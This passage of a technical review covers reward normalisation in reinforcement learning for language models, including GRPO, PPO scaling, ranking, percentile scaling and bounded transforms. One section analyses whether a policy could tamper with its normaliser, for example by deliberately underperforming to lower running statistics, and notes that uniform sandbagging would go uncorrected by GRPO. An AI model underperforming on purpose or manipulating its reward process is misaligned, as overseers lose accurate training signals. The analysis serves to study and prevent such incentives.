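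Their results depended little on the weight. Pass rate, edit precision and the combined edit score each varied by at most 2.5 points as $\lambda$ went from 1/6 to 5/6, a range that extends well beyond the limit. However, they describe these runs as using GRPO. If the runs added the rewards before normalising, the results do not test the bound.

Developers can also avoid the misranking by making the secondary reward conditional on the main one. If every failing program gets a style score of 0, no failing program can have a higher style reward than a passing one, whatever the weights. In the example, the passing program with a style score of 0.49 then gets +1.97 and every failing one gets −2.

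Liu and colleagues did this with length, giving the reward for a short response only if the answer was also correct. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO and from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO. However, the share of responses that exceeded the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3% with GDPO and from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO. The model learned to keep its responses short so easily that reducing the weight of the length reward had little effect at 0.75 or 0.5, and only made a clear difference at 0.25.

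### How the balance moves during training

As the policy gets better at earning a reward, the spread of that reward shrinks, which has opposite effects depending on whether developers add the rewards first or normalise them first. Suppose one pass-or-fail reward checks the answer and another checks the format. At first, responses pass each check half of the time, independently, so both rewards have a variance of 0.25 and equal influence. Later, 95% of responses have the correct format while half still have the correct answer, and the variance of the format reward falls to 0.0475. If the developers add the rewards first, format accounts for only 16% of the variance in the total, and correctness determines most of the update.

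Separate scaling instead magnifies the few format errors that remain. In a group of eight with one such error, the faulty response gets −2.65 for format and the others get +0.38. A correct answer with the format error and a wrong answer in the correct format both have a raw total of 1, but if half of the answers are correct, their scaled totals are −1.65 and −0.62 respectively. Pass-or-fail rewards limit this effect, as they do with a single reward, but graded rewards do not.

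The amplification is useful if the remaining errors are serious, and harmful if they come from a faulty check. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the remaining errors were serious. Both methods almost fully satisfied the length reward within about 100 steps, but after about 400 steps the longest responses in each batch grew sharply under GRPO while they continued to shrink under GDPO. Stronger pressure on the last violations could explain the difference, but GRPO's correctness reward also fell at that point, so the GRPO run may have become unstable for another reason.

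A change in the source of a reward can shift the balance between rewards just as much. If developers retrain a style model and all its scores double, adding the rewards before scaling them doubles the influence of style relative to correctness. Scaling each reward separately cancels this change immediately, but it does not protect against shifts in the policy's behaviour, which also affect the spread of each reward.

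### A controller for the balance

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the balance between rewards during training. Its preference model compares responses along three learned dimensions of quality instead of giving each response a single score. In each dimension, a response's score is its average result against the others in its group. The method standardises these scores separately for each dimension and then adds them.

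A monitor tracks how the variance of the raw scores is divided among the dimensions. If $\alpha_l(t)$ is the share of dimension $l$ at step $t$, the drift from the start of training is

$$D(t) = \sum_l \alpha_l(t)\,\log\frac{\alpha_l(t)}{\alpha_l(0)}.$$

When the drift exceeds 0.2, a controller multiplies the weight of each dimension by $\sqrt{\alpha_l(0)/\alpha_l(t)}$ and rescales the weights to an average of 1. This reduces the weight of dimensions whose share has grown. The controller also raises the KL coefficient by half, up to a limit. Once the drift falls below 0.2, the weights and the coefficient gradually return to their original values.

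The ablations used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for response length.

| Version, after three epochs | Win rate | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 56.5% | 1,600 |
| One mean and spread for all dimensions | 52.3% | 2,104 |
| No controller | 52.8% | 1,742 |
| Controller acts at a drift of 0.05 | 52.4% | 1,538 |
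| Controller acts at a drift of 0.4 | 55.6% | 1,684 |
| Only one dimension | 44.2% | 1,738 |

Separate scaling added about four points and prevented the longer responses that appeared with shared statistics. Umer and colleagues attribute the extra length to a reward dimension that has large raw scores and favours long responses. The win rate also rose with group size, from 47.8% with two responses per group to 56.5% with eight and 56.7% with 16.

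The controller's benefit after three epochs is difficult to explain. The run without it ended with a drift of only 0.11, so a controller with a threshold of 0.2 should have acted only if the drift had been higher earlier. A threshold of 0.4 would have been even harder to reach, but the controller with that threshold also beat the run without one by 2.8 points. After two epochs, the run without the controller was ahead, at 55.9% against 54.0%. The results include no measure of variation between runs, and part of the difference may be chance. The evidence is stronger after five epochs, when the drift without the controller had reached 0.27. The win rate was then 47.8% without it and 56.5% with it, and a smaller preference model showed a similar gap.

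The rule also has a weakness when the policy masters one dimension. Suppose all three dimensions start with equal shares and the variance of one falls to a tenth of its initial value. The drift is then 0.25, which activates the controller. The mastered dimension's share is now only 5%, so one update gives it 3.2 times the weight of each of the others. Separate scaling has already magnified the small differences that remain in this dimension, and the controller magnifies them again. Each further update multiplies the ratio between the weights by another 3.2 until the drift falls below the threshold.

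## Whether a policy can exploit its own normaliser

A policy can exploit its normaliser in two senses. Training can drift towards whatever the normaliser overweights, as when GRPO favours the reward with the largest spread, a problem MO-GRPO addresses. A policy could also gain by changing the statistics themselves, for example by doing badly for a while so that the running mean falls and later responses get higher normalised rewards. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar distinction, using "reward tampering" for cases where an agent improperly influences the process that produces its reward and excluding cases where it merely games a reward function.

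In several experiments described above, the policy drifts towards what the normaliser overweights. Whether a policy can benefit from shifting its own normaliser's statistics is a separate question that depends mainly on how training assigns credit.

### Why ordinary training gives no credit for it

Suppose a batch has 512 responses, the running mean is 0.7, the running spread is 0.2 and $\beta = 0.99$. The policy earns 0.5 on one response when it could have earned 0.9. The advantage of that response is −1 instead of +1, so the update makes it less likely. The low reward also lowers the next running mean by $0.01\times 0.4/512$, or about 0.000008, which raises every advantage in the next step by about 0.00004.

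The response that caused this small gain gets no credit for it, because the algorithm multiplies each response's advantage by the gradient of that response's log-probability and treats the mean and spread as constants. The current policy does affect the total normalised reward over a training run by changing later statistics, but no term in the update represents this effect. Comparing responses within a step cannot reveal it either, because the same statistics normalise all of them.

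By the baseline theorem, the gain would also leave the expected policy update unchanged, because a lower mean adds the same amount to every later advantage.

Everitt and colleagues analyse a formal counterpart called current-reward-function optimisation. In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and two tiles determine whether each kind of object counts as +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function wrongly favours rocks until the agent visits a user who corrects it. An agent that maximises whatever reward it will receive sets both tiles to +1 and collects everything. An agent that judges its plans by the current reward function, ignoring that its later actions may follow a different one, has no reason to touch the tiles or avoid the user, so it ends up gathering diamonds. Treating the normaliser's statistics as constants at each update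 has much the same effect on a policy's incentive to manipulate them.

PPO's reward scaling is a partial exception because it updates the spread at every step of an episode. An early action can therefore change the divisor for later rewards in the same episode, and those rewards count towards the action's return. The effect is tiny for most of training because each new value has little weight in a cumulative average.

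### When a response changes its groupmates' rewards

GRPO credits a response for lowering its group's mean reward if that response can change the rewards of others in the group. This happens when developers reward diversity, because how unusual an answer is depends on the other answers. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) derives the consequences.

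Let $\text{own}(y)$ be the reward that response $y$ can expect for itself, and $\text{ext}(y)$ the total reward that the other $G-1$ responses can expect when $y$ is in their group. Without division by the spread, GRPO's expected update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\text{own}(y) - \frac{1}{G-1}\,\text{ext}(y)\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right].$$

For an ordinary reward, which doesn't depend on the group, $\text{ext}(y)$ is the same for every $y$ and drops out, so a response can't gain by affecting the other responses' rewards. When the reward does depend on the group, $\text{ext}(y)$ has a minus sign, so a response gains by lowering the others' rewards. The gradient of the group's average reward would instead include this effect with a plus sign and full weight.

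In a group of two responses, a bonus for differing from each other raises both rewards equally, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. In a larger group of $G$ responses, the bonus keeps a fraction $\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}$ of its proper weight, which is a third for four responses and always less than half.

Gao and colleagues tested this on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered four-option prompts with a single letter. The options had fixed qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and an answer earned a bonus for differing from the others in its group. All 12 runs for which the theory gives an exact prediction ended within 0.018 of it, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and observed probabilities of the four options. The theory has no exact formula for division by the standard deviation, so the researchers computed its effect numerically. The table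 shows the probability of the best option after training converges.

| Group size | No division, predicted | With division, predicted | With division, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | – |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.686 | 0.695 |
| 6 | 0.813 | 0.814 | – |
| 8 | 0.792 | 0.713 | 0.717 |

The division moves the end point by up to 0.19, and the size of the shift has no simple relationship to group size. By the paper's formula, the policy with the highest group reward would choose the best option 54% of the time. With four responses, the division therefore happens to bring the policy closer to what the developers asked for.

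It did not help in a more realistic test, where the model had to reproduce how people in various countries answer survey questions. With two responses per question, GRPO collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49 without the division and 0.51 with it. With four responses, the error was 0.18 without the division and 0.21 with it. A corrected estimator, which credits each response with the change it causes in the group's mean reward, reduced the error to 0.08 with two responses and 0.07 with four.

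These policies learn different behaviour because their responses affect the group's statistics. The advantage formula causes this effect, and the experimental results can be explained without assuming that the model knows about the normaliser or plans around it.

### What a far-sighted learner would gain

Suppose a learner did maximise the sum of its later normalised rewards, discounted by a factor $g$ per update. Whether underperforming would increase that sum depends on the normaliser.

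Take a moving average that is subtracted from each reward, without any division. If the learner gives up an amount $d$ now, the mean is lower by $(1-\beta)\beta^{k-1}d$ after $k$ updates, and the later centred rewards are higher by the same amount. The discounted gain is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} g^k(1-\beta)\beta^{k-1}d = d\,\frac{g(1-\beta)}{1-g\beta}.$$

The learner recovers less than $d$ if $g$ is below 1, and exactly $d$ if $g = 1$. At $\beta = 0.99$, it recovers 8% of its loss if $g = 0.9$, 50% if $g = 0.99$ and 91% if $g = 0.999$. Underperforming therefore never gives the learner a net gain, and if training ends after finitely many updates, even a learner that doesn't discount loses slightly.

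Economists study the same trade-off in planning. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled an enterprise whose future targets depend partly on its current performance, so it must weigh the reward for doing better now against harder targets later.

The result does not hold for a cumulative average, because early rewards have a lasting influence on it. Giving up $d$ at update $n$ lowers the mean by $d/N$ at every later update $N$, so over a run of $T$ updates the undiscounted gain is about $d\ln(T/n)$. A learner that gave up 1 point at update 100 of 1,000 would get back about 2.3 points, or only about 0.6 with a discount factor of $g = 0.99$.

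Scaling without centring creates a stronger incentive, because a smaller spread raises every later normalised reward as long as rewards are positive. Suppose one policy earns 2 or 4 with equal probability, and another earns 0.9 or 1.1. The first has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, so its scaled rewards average 3. The second has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its scaled rewards average 10, even though its highest raw reward is below the first policy's lowest. If rewards are negative, the incentive reverses, because a larger spread shrinks the scaled penalties.

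Switching to the steady policy increases the total scaled reward only after a long delay, because the old rewards and the jump in the mean keep the running spread large at first. At $\beta = 0.99$, the average scaled reward stays below 3 for the first 386 updates, and the total takes about 650 updates to catch up with the better policy's. A learner with $g = 0.99$ would therefore keep the better policy, while one with $g = 0.999$ would switch.

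In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this dependence on the horizon in general. In their model, the agent's actions can change the parameters of the reward function. They had human preferences in mind, but a normaliser's mean and spread are also parameters of this kind. They prove that a learner with a long enough horizon will make an irreversible change to the parameters if this leads to a higher long-run average reward than any policy that avoids the change. A moving average is reversible, so the theorem does not strictly cover it, but the steady policy follows the same pattern while it stays steady.

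A short horizon does not remove every such incentive. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which earns a recommender immediate reward but later reduces its users' trust. GRPO's response to group-dependent rewards also does not require planning ahead, because the whole effect occurs within one step.

If a normaliser centres and scales rewards using up-to-date statistics, every policy's average normalised reward is zero. A learner could then average above zero only while its raw rewards rise faster than the running mean can follow.

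### How credit could cross updates

A language model that keeps notes between episodes could carry out a plan that spans several updates of the normaliser's statistics. For training to reinforce the plan, the return must also include rewards from the later episodes. Some forms of meta-learning, in which an outer training process improves how an inner one learns, do this by summing rewards over many episodes or updates.

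Selection among whole training runs can have the same effect. Population-based training runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest. The copies inherit the parameters, so the method can favour behaviour that increases reward only after several updates, even if each learner's own algorithm does not optimise for future reward.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this directly in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data caused by its own behaviour. The paper calls an incentive present if the behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if the algorithm would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and experience.

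The first test resembles a policy that shrinks the running spread of its own rewards. A learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of 0, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting 0 for both minimises the expected loss at any single step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first has no variance at the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes the first number's whole variance from the next step's loss. Ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to do this, but population-based training with large populations often did.

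In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 points and raises the next by 1 point. With a discount factor of zero, the agent should always defect, and a plain policy gradient learned to do so. Population-based training often led to cooperation, especially with large populations and short intervals. An outer policy gradient did too when it maximised the total reward over several steps, but not when it counted only one. The incentive here is stronger than any that moving-average centring creates, because cooperating raises the next reward by twice as much as it lowers the current one.

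Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, also failed in 10 of 30 runs despite a discount factor of zero. It usually repeated its last action, so its data mostly paired cooperation with the reward for having cooperated before. These failures required a particular starting state and an artificial first memory, and without them the agent always learned to defect. A running normaliser could create a similar correlation. A policy that has been steady for a while receives high scaled rewards, and a method that compares averages from different periods would attribute them to the policy's current behaviour.

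Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that one learner's efforts to raise later rewards benefit another. It reduced the problem to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, although ten learners with the shortest interval still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not help in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests more. The learners were all tiny, and none was a language model.

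Developers of language models could introduce the same kind of selection by comparing runs on normalised reward. Suppose one run has levelled off at a success rate of 80%, so its normalised reward averages 0. Another is at 40% and gains 0.1 percentage points per update. At $\beta = 0.99$, the second run's running mean lags about 10 points behind its success rate, so its normalised reward averages about 0.2. A developer who kept the run with the higher normalised reward would keep the second, which succeeds half as often as the first.

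The earlier calculation also fails if runs are selected only on their results at the end of an interval, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Giving up $d$ of reward on each of the 50 updates before the evaluation lowers the running mean by about $0.4d$, which makes the final result look better, and the lost reward is not counted. Scoring all runs on raw reward, or with one shared mean and spread, removes both problems.

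### Rigging and influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives precise definitions for an agent that learns its reward function while it acts. In the paper's example, a child can become a banker, which earns reward easily, or a doctor, which earns less. The child asks one parent which to become and adopts the answer as the goal.

Suppose a child decides whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking one parent. The learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment alone determine the reward function, for example if both parents always agree. It is unriggable, which is a weaker condition, if the child's choices do not change the expected reward function, for example if each parent's answer is an independent coin flip. It is riggable if the mother always says banker and the father always says doctor, since the child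 can then choose the goal by choosing whom to ask.

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin flip decides whether it plays chess as white or black, and it is normally rewarded for winning. Before the flip, the agent can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white victory is one half either way, but the agent gains by reversing the rule and then losing on purpose.

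A normaliser with memory fits the definition of a riggable process if its final mean and spread are treated as the learned reward function, because a policy that earns more raises the mean and so changes the expected function. The fit is imperfect because Armstrong and colleagues evaluate a whole history with the function learned at its end, whereas a running normaliser normalises each reward with the current statistics. Their agent also plans around how its actions affect the learning process, which a policy gradient does not do.

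The same outcome is also best under all of a normaliser's possible reward functions, at least for episodes of equal length, whereas the better career depends on whether the banker's or the doctor's reward function applies. A learner that sacrifices raw reward to improve its statistics therefore does worse under every version of its reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions makes the best policy one that is certain to lose reward under all of them. The steady policy with rewards of 0.9 and 1.1 takes this kind of loss.

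Armstrong and colleagues used Q-learning to train agents in a small grid world. Collecting money gave a banker a reward of 10, collecting a stethoscope gave a doctor a reward of 1, and each step subtracted 0.1. The agent could ask its parents which career to pursue. When both parents would have said doctor, it learned not to ask. It stayed undecided and took the money for a nominal reward of 4.9, although its reward under the correct function was −0.1.

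Their remedy is to use the reward function the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. The equivalent for a normaliser is to freeze its reference statistics so that later behaviour cannot change them.

### Evidence from language models

No published study appears to show a fine-tuned language model deliberately steering its own normaliser. The closest is work by Gao and colleagues, in which a trained language model converged to a different policy through its effect on group statistics. This convergence follows from the estimator rather than from deliberate steering.

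The credit-assignment argument applies only to behaviour that training would teach. A model that already had a reason to underperform, and knew how its rewards were normalised, would not need training to reinforce the plan. If it underperformed on only some responses to a prompt, GRPO would make those responses less likely. If it underperformed equally on all of them, every advantage would be zero and GRPO would not correct it. A running mean would at first give all these responses negative advantages, but the advantages would shrink towards zero as the mean adapted.

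## Replacing the running scale with constants, ranks, percentiles or bounded functions

Freezing the statistics stops a policy from changing its own reward scale. Some methods don't use a mean and standard deviation at all. Instead, they divide rewards by a constant, keep only the order of the responses, measure spread with percentiles, or pass each reward through a fixed bounded function.

### Constants

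The simplest replacement divides every reward by the same constant, $\tilde r = r/c$. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) compared this with PPO's running reward scaling on simulated robot tasks, and the constant performed equally well. On three of the tasks, scaling the rewards more than doubled the average reward, so the size of the rewards mattered, but the scale did not need to be updated during training.

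Hsu and colleagues suspect that scaling helps by bringing the rewards close to the value network's first predictions. If the rewards are much larger than these predictions, they dominate the advantages and the network contributes little. The three tasks that benefited most from scaling were also those where it changed the distribution of early advantages most, which supports this explanation. PPO also normalised the advantages in these runs, which cancels a constant factor in the policy update, so an effect through the value network is plausible. The reward functions never changed during training, so the comparison doesn't test how scaling handles a new source of reward.

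In *RIFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested constant rewards on a fixed set of answers. They sampled eight answers to each of several thousand mathematics problems, gave correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones a negative constant, and trained the model on these answers and rewards. The loss uses the log-probability of correct answers but the plain probability of wrong ones, because with a logarithm it would fall without limit as the probability of a wrong answer approached zero. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, with the standard deviation over three runs.

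| Rewards | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct 1, wrong −0.2 | 37.5 ± 1.1 |
| Correct 1, wrong −0.5 | 36.8 ± 1.5 |
| Correct 1, wrong −0.8 | 37.2 ± 1.6 |
| Group mean and standard deviation, as in GRPO | 36.6 ± 1.7 |
| Group mean subtracted, result multiplied by the success rate | 35.3 ± 1.7 |
| Raw reward multiplied by the success rate | 36.0 ± 1.8 |

All three constants beat all three forms of group normalisation, but the smallest gap is only 0.2 points and the ranges overlap.

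The constants also shift the balance between correct and wrong answers. If six of eight answers are correct, constants of 1 and −0.2 give the correct answers a total weight of 6 and the wrong ones a total of −0.4. GRPO's normalisation gives totals of 3.46 and −3.46, whatever the two constants are. If all eight answers are correct, the constants still make them more likely, while GRPO's advantages are zero. The constants therefore make training more like supervised learning on correct answers, which may explain any benefit they have.

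The answers come from the starting model, so success rates in the training data never change. In online training with the same constants, the average reward would rise from 0.1 to 0.94 as the success rate rose from 25% to 95%. Without a baseline, the update would then increase the probability of nearly every sampled response.

A badly chosen constant can harm training. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues, 2026) trains a 14-billion-parameter model to write programs that select items from a catalogue. Items have individual values, pairs of items add or subtract value, and the selection must satisfy several constraints. The main reward term divides the selection's score by an estimate of the highest possible score and limits the result to between 0 and 1. It is zero if the selection violates any constraint. The estimate depends only on the problem, so it stays the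 same as the policy improves.

Part of this estimate is the most that pairs could contribute. The original version multiplies the average positive pair value by the number of pairs that could fit in the selection. An ablation instead added up the largest pair values. Suppose a selection can hold 10 items, which form 45 pairs, and the catalogue has 200 positive pair values spread evenly between 0 and 20. The original estimate is $45\times 10 = 450$, while the sum of the 45 largest values is about 799. If the items' individual values are negligible, a selection that scores 400 is normalised to 0.89 under the first estimate and 0.50 under the second.

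This change cut the share of outputs that satisfied all constraints from 97.8% to 70.4%. The three seeds ended at 57.5%, 55.2% and 98.5%, whereas the standard deviation between seeds in the original version was 0.15 points.

The larger divisor reduced the weight of the main reward term relative to the terms for output format and for running without errors, which the ablation did not change. Violating a constraint therefore mattered less to the total reward. Dividing the whole reward would have had no effect, because GRPO standardised the total afterwards. This explanation fits the errors, since 829 of the 3,000 outputs violated constraints and only 59 ran out of time. But Massoudi and colleagues did not test it, and it does not account for the seed that was unaffected.

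### Ranks

Ranking keeps the order of the responses and discards the distances between their scores. For $n$ comparable responses, with rank 1 for the lowest score and $n$ for the highest, a common formula is

$$\rho = \frac{2(\text{rank}-1)}{n-1} - 1.$$

If five responses are ranked from worst to best and the ranks are spaced evenly, their rewards are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. These values stay the same if a retrained reward model doubles every score and adds 3. They also stay the same if retraining stretches some parts of the scale more than others, a change that subtracting a mean and dividing by a spread would not fully remove.

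In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this formula for a reward that encourages a model to rely on its written reasoning. They shuffle the reasoning steps and use a frozen copy of the starting model to measure how much the log-probability of the original answer falls. This drop depends partly on how confident the frozen model is about the question, so they rank the drops among the correct responses in each group. They multiply the rank by a weight and add it to the reward of 1 for a correct answer. Wrong answers get no such bonus or penalty.

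They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five difficulty settings. The truncation score is an older measure that cuts the reasoning short instead of shuffling it.

| Extra reward | Weight | Raw score | Ranked score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| Shuffling | 1.0 | 34.5 | 39.8 |
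| Shuffling | 0.3 | – | 41.3 |
| Truncation | 1.0 | 30.2 | 34.0 |

Ranking improved both measures, and with the shuffling score it made the extra reward helpful instead of harmful. The table doesn't show variation between training runs, so the 1.8-point lead over training without the extra reward is less certain than the 5.3-point gain from ranking. Ranking also centres the scores and limits their range. Yu and colleagues did not compare it with standardising the scores among correct responses, which would have many of the same effects.

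The weight matters even with ranks. At a weight of 1, the lowest-ranked correct response gets a total of $1-1 = 0$, the same as a wrong answer. If four of eight responses are correct, the group mean is 0.5, so this correct response gets a negative advantage. At a weight of 0.3, correct responses get totals between 0.7 and 1.3, always above wrong ones. This may be why the smaller weight did better.

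Ranking discards the size of the differences between scores. If four responses score 9.0, 8.9, 8.8 and 1.0, their ranked values are 1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1. The gap of 0.1 between the second and third counts as much as the gap of 7.8 between the third and fourth. Normalising by the mean and standard deviation would give 0.61, 0.58, 0.55 and −1.73, which still singles out the poor response. If all the scores are nearly equal, ranking spreads them over the full range from −1 to 1 even when the differences are only noise. With pass-or-fail rewards, most responses tie, and a program that breaks ties arbitrarily treats identical results as different.

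### Which responses to rank together

A rank also depends on the other scores in the comparison. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, faced this problem when they trained a model for use with best-of-$N$ sampling, in which the user draws $N$ responses and keeps the best. A response wins only if the other $N-1$ all score lower. If $P$ is the probability that one response scores lower, the method multiplies the advantage by

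$$w = N P^{N-1}.$$

For $N = 8$, a response at the 90th percentile gets a weight of 3.8 and one at the median gets 0.06, so an error in $P$ greatly changes the update.

In one experiment, a model generated protein sequences without a prompt, and the reward depended only on the share of water-repelling amino acids. All rewards were comparable, so the program estimated $P$ from the 4,000 most recent ones. A small batch would have given noisier ranks, because a mediocre sequence can rank first when the rest of the batch is poor.

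In a second experiment, each prompt contained a protein sequence, and the model had to write another with the opposite tendency to repel water. A reward of 5 might be excellent for a difficult prompt and mediocre for an easy one, so Ousherovitch and Tewari argue that a percentile computed from past rewards on different prompts is invalid. They instead ranked 25 responses to the same prompt against each other.

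If a shared history contains equal numbers of rewards from a hard prompt (between 2 and 5) and an easy one (between 6 and 9), the best response to the hard prompt is only at the 50th percentile, so its weight is 0.06. If it is instead ranked first among 25 responses to its own prompt, its weight is 6.1 under the paper's formula for estimating $P$. The experiments did not compare the two kinds of ranking on the same task, so the case against a shared history depends on this reasoning.

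A reward history also becomes outdated when the policy improves, even if there are no prompts. If every new response scores higher than all 4,000 stored ones, every new response gets the same percentile. The method divides the weights by their batch average, so they all become 1 and the preference for the best responses disappears until newer rewards fill the history.

### Percentiles

Percentiles can measure spread without giving a few extreme values much influence. DreamerV3, a 2023 reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a policy inside a learned model of its environment, uses a moving average of the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns:

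$$S \leftarrow \beta S + (1-\beta)(P_{95}-P_5), \qquad \tilde G = \frac{G}{\max(1,S)}.$$

The lower limit of 1 keeps the division from magnifying noise when rewards are rare and most returns are near zero.

Suppose 99 of 100 returns are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and the last is 1,000. The outlier raises the standard deviation from 2.9 to 99, so dividing by it makes the differences between the other returns 34 times smaller than they would be without the outlier. The distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles stays near 9.

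This protection ends abruptly once more than 5% of the returns are extreme. With six returns of 1,000 instead of one, the 95th percentile jumps to 1,000 and the distance grows about a hundredfold. A policy that slowly becomes better at reaching a rare, large reward will eventually cross this threshold. For pass-or-fail rewards, the distance is never more than 1, so the lower limit always applies and the method does not scale them.

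Like a running standard deviation, the moving average lags. If the distance jumps from 10 to 100, the scaled returns are at first ten times too large. At $\beta = 0.999$ and one update per step, the divisor reaches 55 after 693 steps, so the scaled returns are still 1.8 times too large.

In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) added percentile scaling and several other parts of DreamerV3 to PPO, and tested the result on 57 Atari games and 35 simulated control tasks. They applied the divisor to the advantages instead of the returns. DreamerV3's decay of 0.99 was sometimes too fast, and returns on the control tasks could drift down to zero, so the team used slower decays of 0.995 for those tasks and 0.999 for Atari.

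By itself, percentile scaling slightly improved results on Atari with raw rewards and slightly worsened them with clipped rewards. It worked best when combined with PPO's usual advantage normalisation. The order of the two steps matters because percentile scaling uses a common divisor, which normalising each minibatch afterwards would cancel.

Developers could also use the smoothed percentiles as bounds, mapping the 5th to 0 and the 95th to 1 and clipping rewards outside that range. An outlier then cannot produce an extreme reward. But if the average reward suddenly rises past the old 95th percentile, most new responses get a reward of 1 until the bounds adjust, and the policy cannot learn from those rewards which responses are better.

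### Symlog

A fixed curve can compress large values without any statistics. DreamerV3 uses the symmetric logarithm, or symlog:

$$\operatorname{symlog}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1).$$

The function turns 1 into 0.69, 100 into 4.6 and 1,600 into 7.4. It has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that one network can handle returns of very different sizes.

DreamerV3 applies symlog to the value network's targets and reverses it when reading the predictions, so the rewards keep their units. The predictions can still be too low when returns vary. If a state leads to a return of 0 or 100 with equal probability, the average of the transformed returns is 2.31. Reversing the transformation gives a prediction of 9 instead of the true average of 50.

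Symlog had the largest effect of all the additions that Sullivan and colleagues tested. It greatly improved PPO on Atari with raw rewards, where maximum scores range from 10 to 89 million across games. With all the additions, PPO on raw rewards recovered most of the performance of PPO with clipped rewards. On tasks with clipped or already well-scaled rewards, symlog made results slightly worse. Symlog is therefore most useful when the reward scale varies widely and developers do not want to clip.

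### Logistic functions and saturation

The logistic function maps any score to a value between 0 and 1:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, apply the sigmoid to the difference between a response's score and a reference response's score, $\tilde r = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$. This equals the reward model's predicted probability that people would prefer the response to the reference. If retraining the reward model adds a constant to every score, the difference stays the same as long as the retrained model also scores the reference.

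"Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF" argues that a reward should be bounded and should grow quickly at first, then level off. Very high scores often come from errors in the reward model, and a bounded reward gives the policy little to gain from pursuing them. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the paper's method had a win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 at least five percentage points higher than the other reward transformations tested.

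A bounded reward also limits how far the best policy can move from the reference model. Under a KL penalty with coefficient $b$, the best policy's reward minus its penalty must be at least the reference model's reward, because the reference model has no penalty. The best policy can gain at most 1 in reward, so its KL divergence is at most $1/b$, or 20 at $b = 0.05$. An unbounded reward gives no such limit.

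The drawback of bounded functions is that they saturate. The logistic function separates scores of 0 and 2 by 0.38, but scores of 6 and 8 by only 0.002. This weak signal is useful if the policy reaches high scores by exploiting the reward model, but if its responses really have improved, the policy can no longer learn much from the difference between a good response and a better one. The KL penalty does not shrink with the signal, so it can pull the policy back towards the reference model.

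*MedGRPO* (2025), which trains one model on medical videos from several datasets, fits a separate logistic function for each dataset and task. The median performance on each then earns the same reward, so an easy dataset does not dominate a hard one. But the fit can go out of date as the model improves. Suppose the median score on a hard task is 0.12 and the curve is $\sigma(40(x-0.12))$. Improving from 0.12 to 0.20 raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.96, but improving from 0.30 to 0.40 adds only 0.0007. Refitting the curve restores the signal but changes the reward for every score, so a value network would have to adjust.

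GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can undo the saturation. If half of a group scores 6 and half scores 8, the transformed rewards differ by only 0.002, but the division still produces advantages of −1 and +1. This restores the policy's learning signal if the improvement is real, but also restores the incentive to exploit errors in the reward model. To keep the protection against such exploitation, developers have to leave out the division or use a divisor that does not shrink with the spread of the transformed rewards.

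The logistic function preserves the order of individual scores, but it can also change which policy is best. A policy that always scores 2 has an average transformed reward of 0.88. A policy that scores 0 or 8 with equal probability has a higher average score, 4, but an average transformed reward of only 0.75. The transformation therefore favours steady results over occasional excellent ones, even when no statistics have shifted.
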